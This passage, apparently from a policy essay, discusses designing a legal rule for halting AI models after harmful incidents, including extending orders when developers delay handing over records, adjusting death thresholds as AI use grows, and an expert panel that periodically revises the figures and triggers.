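It also gives the developer a reason to stall, because the developer usually holds the records that investigators need. The rule should therefore extend the order by one day for every day the developer is late in handing them over. The regulator's own delays would not extend the order.

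**Inflation and wider use make a fixed level easier to reach.** A price index can correct for inflation, but wider use is harder to correct for. To keep level-two orders equally rare as use grows, the legislature would have to raise the number of deaths as well, so more people could die before a model was stopped. It might accept that for ordinary accidents if the rate per use was falling, but it should vote on the change openly rather than leave it to a formula. Level three should stay at 100 deaths, because a model that causes a disaster on that scale is no less dangerous when more people use AI.

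The triggers that don't require damage can also go out of date, as models gain abilities that nobody thought to list. Gomez and colleagues suggest regular updates and point to the EU's annual review of its list of banned AI practices. A review panel for the halt rule could publish how often each level applied, how many halt orders were false alarms and which incidents the rule missed, then recommend new figures and triggers.

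A review is easy to ignore if it has no automatic effect. The legislature could let the figures expire every three years and have the panel's recommended figures take effect unless legislators vote for different ones. That would shift some power from elected politicians to experts, so the law should limit how far the panel can move a figure at one time, for instance by letting it at most double or halve the figure.
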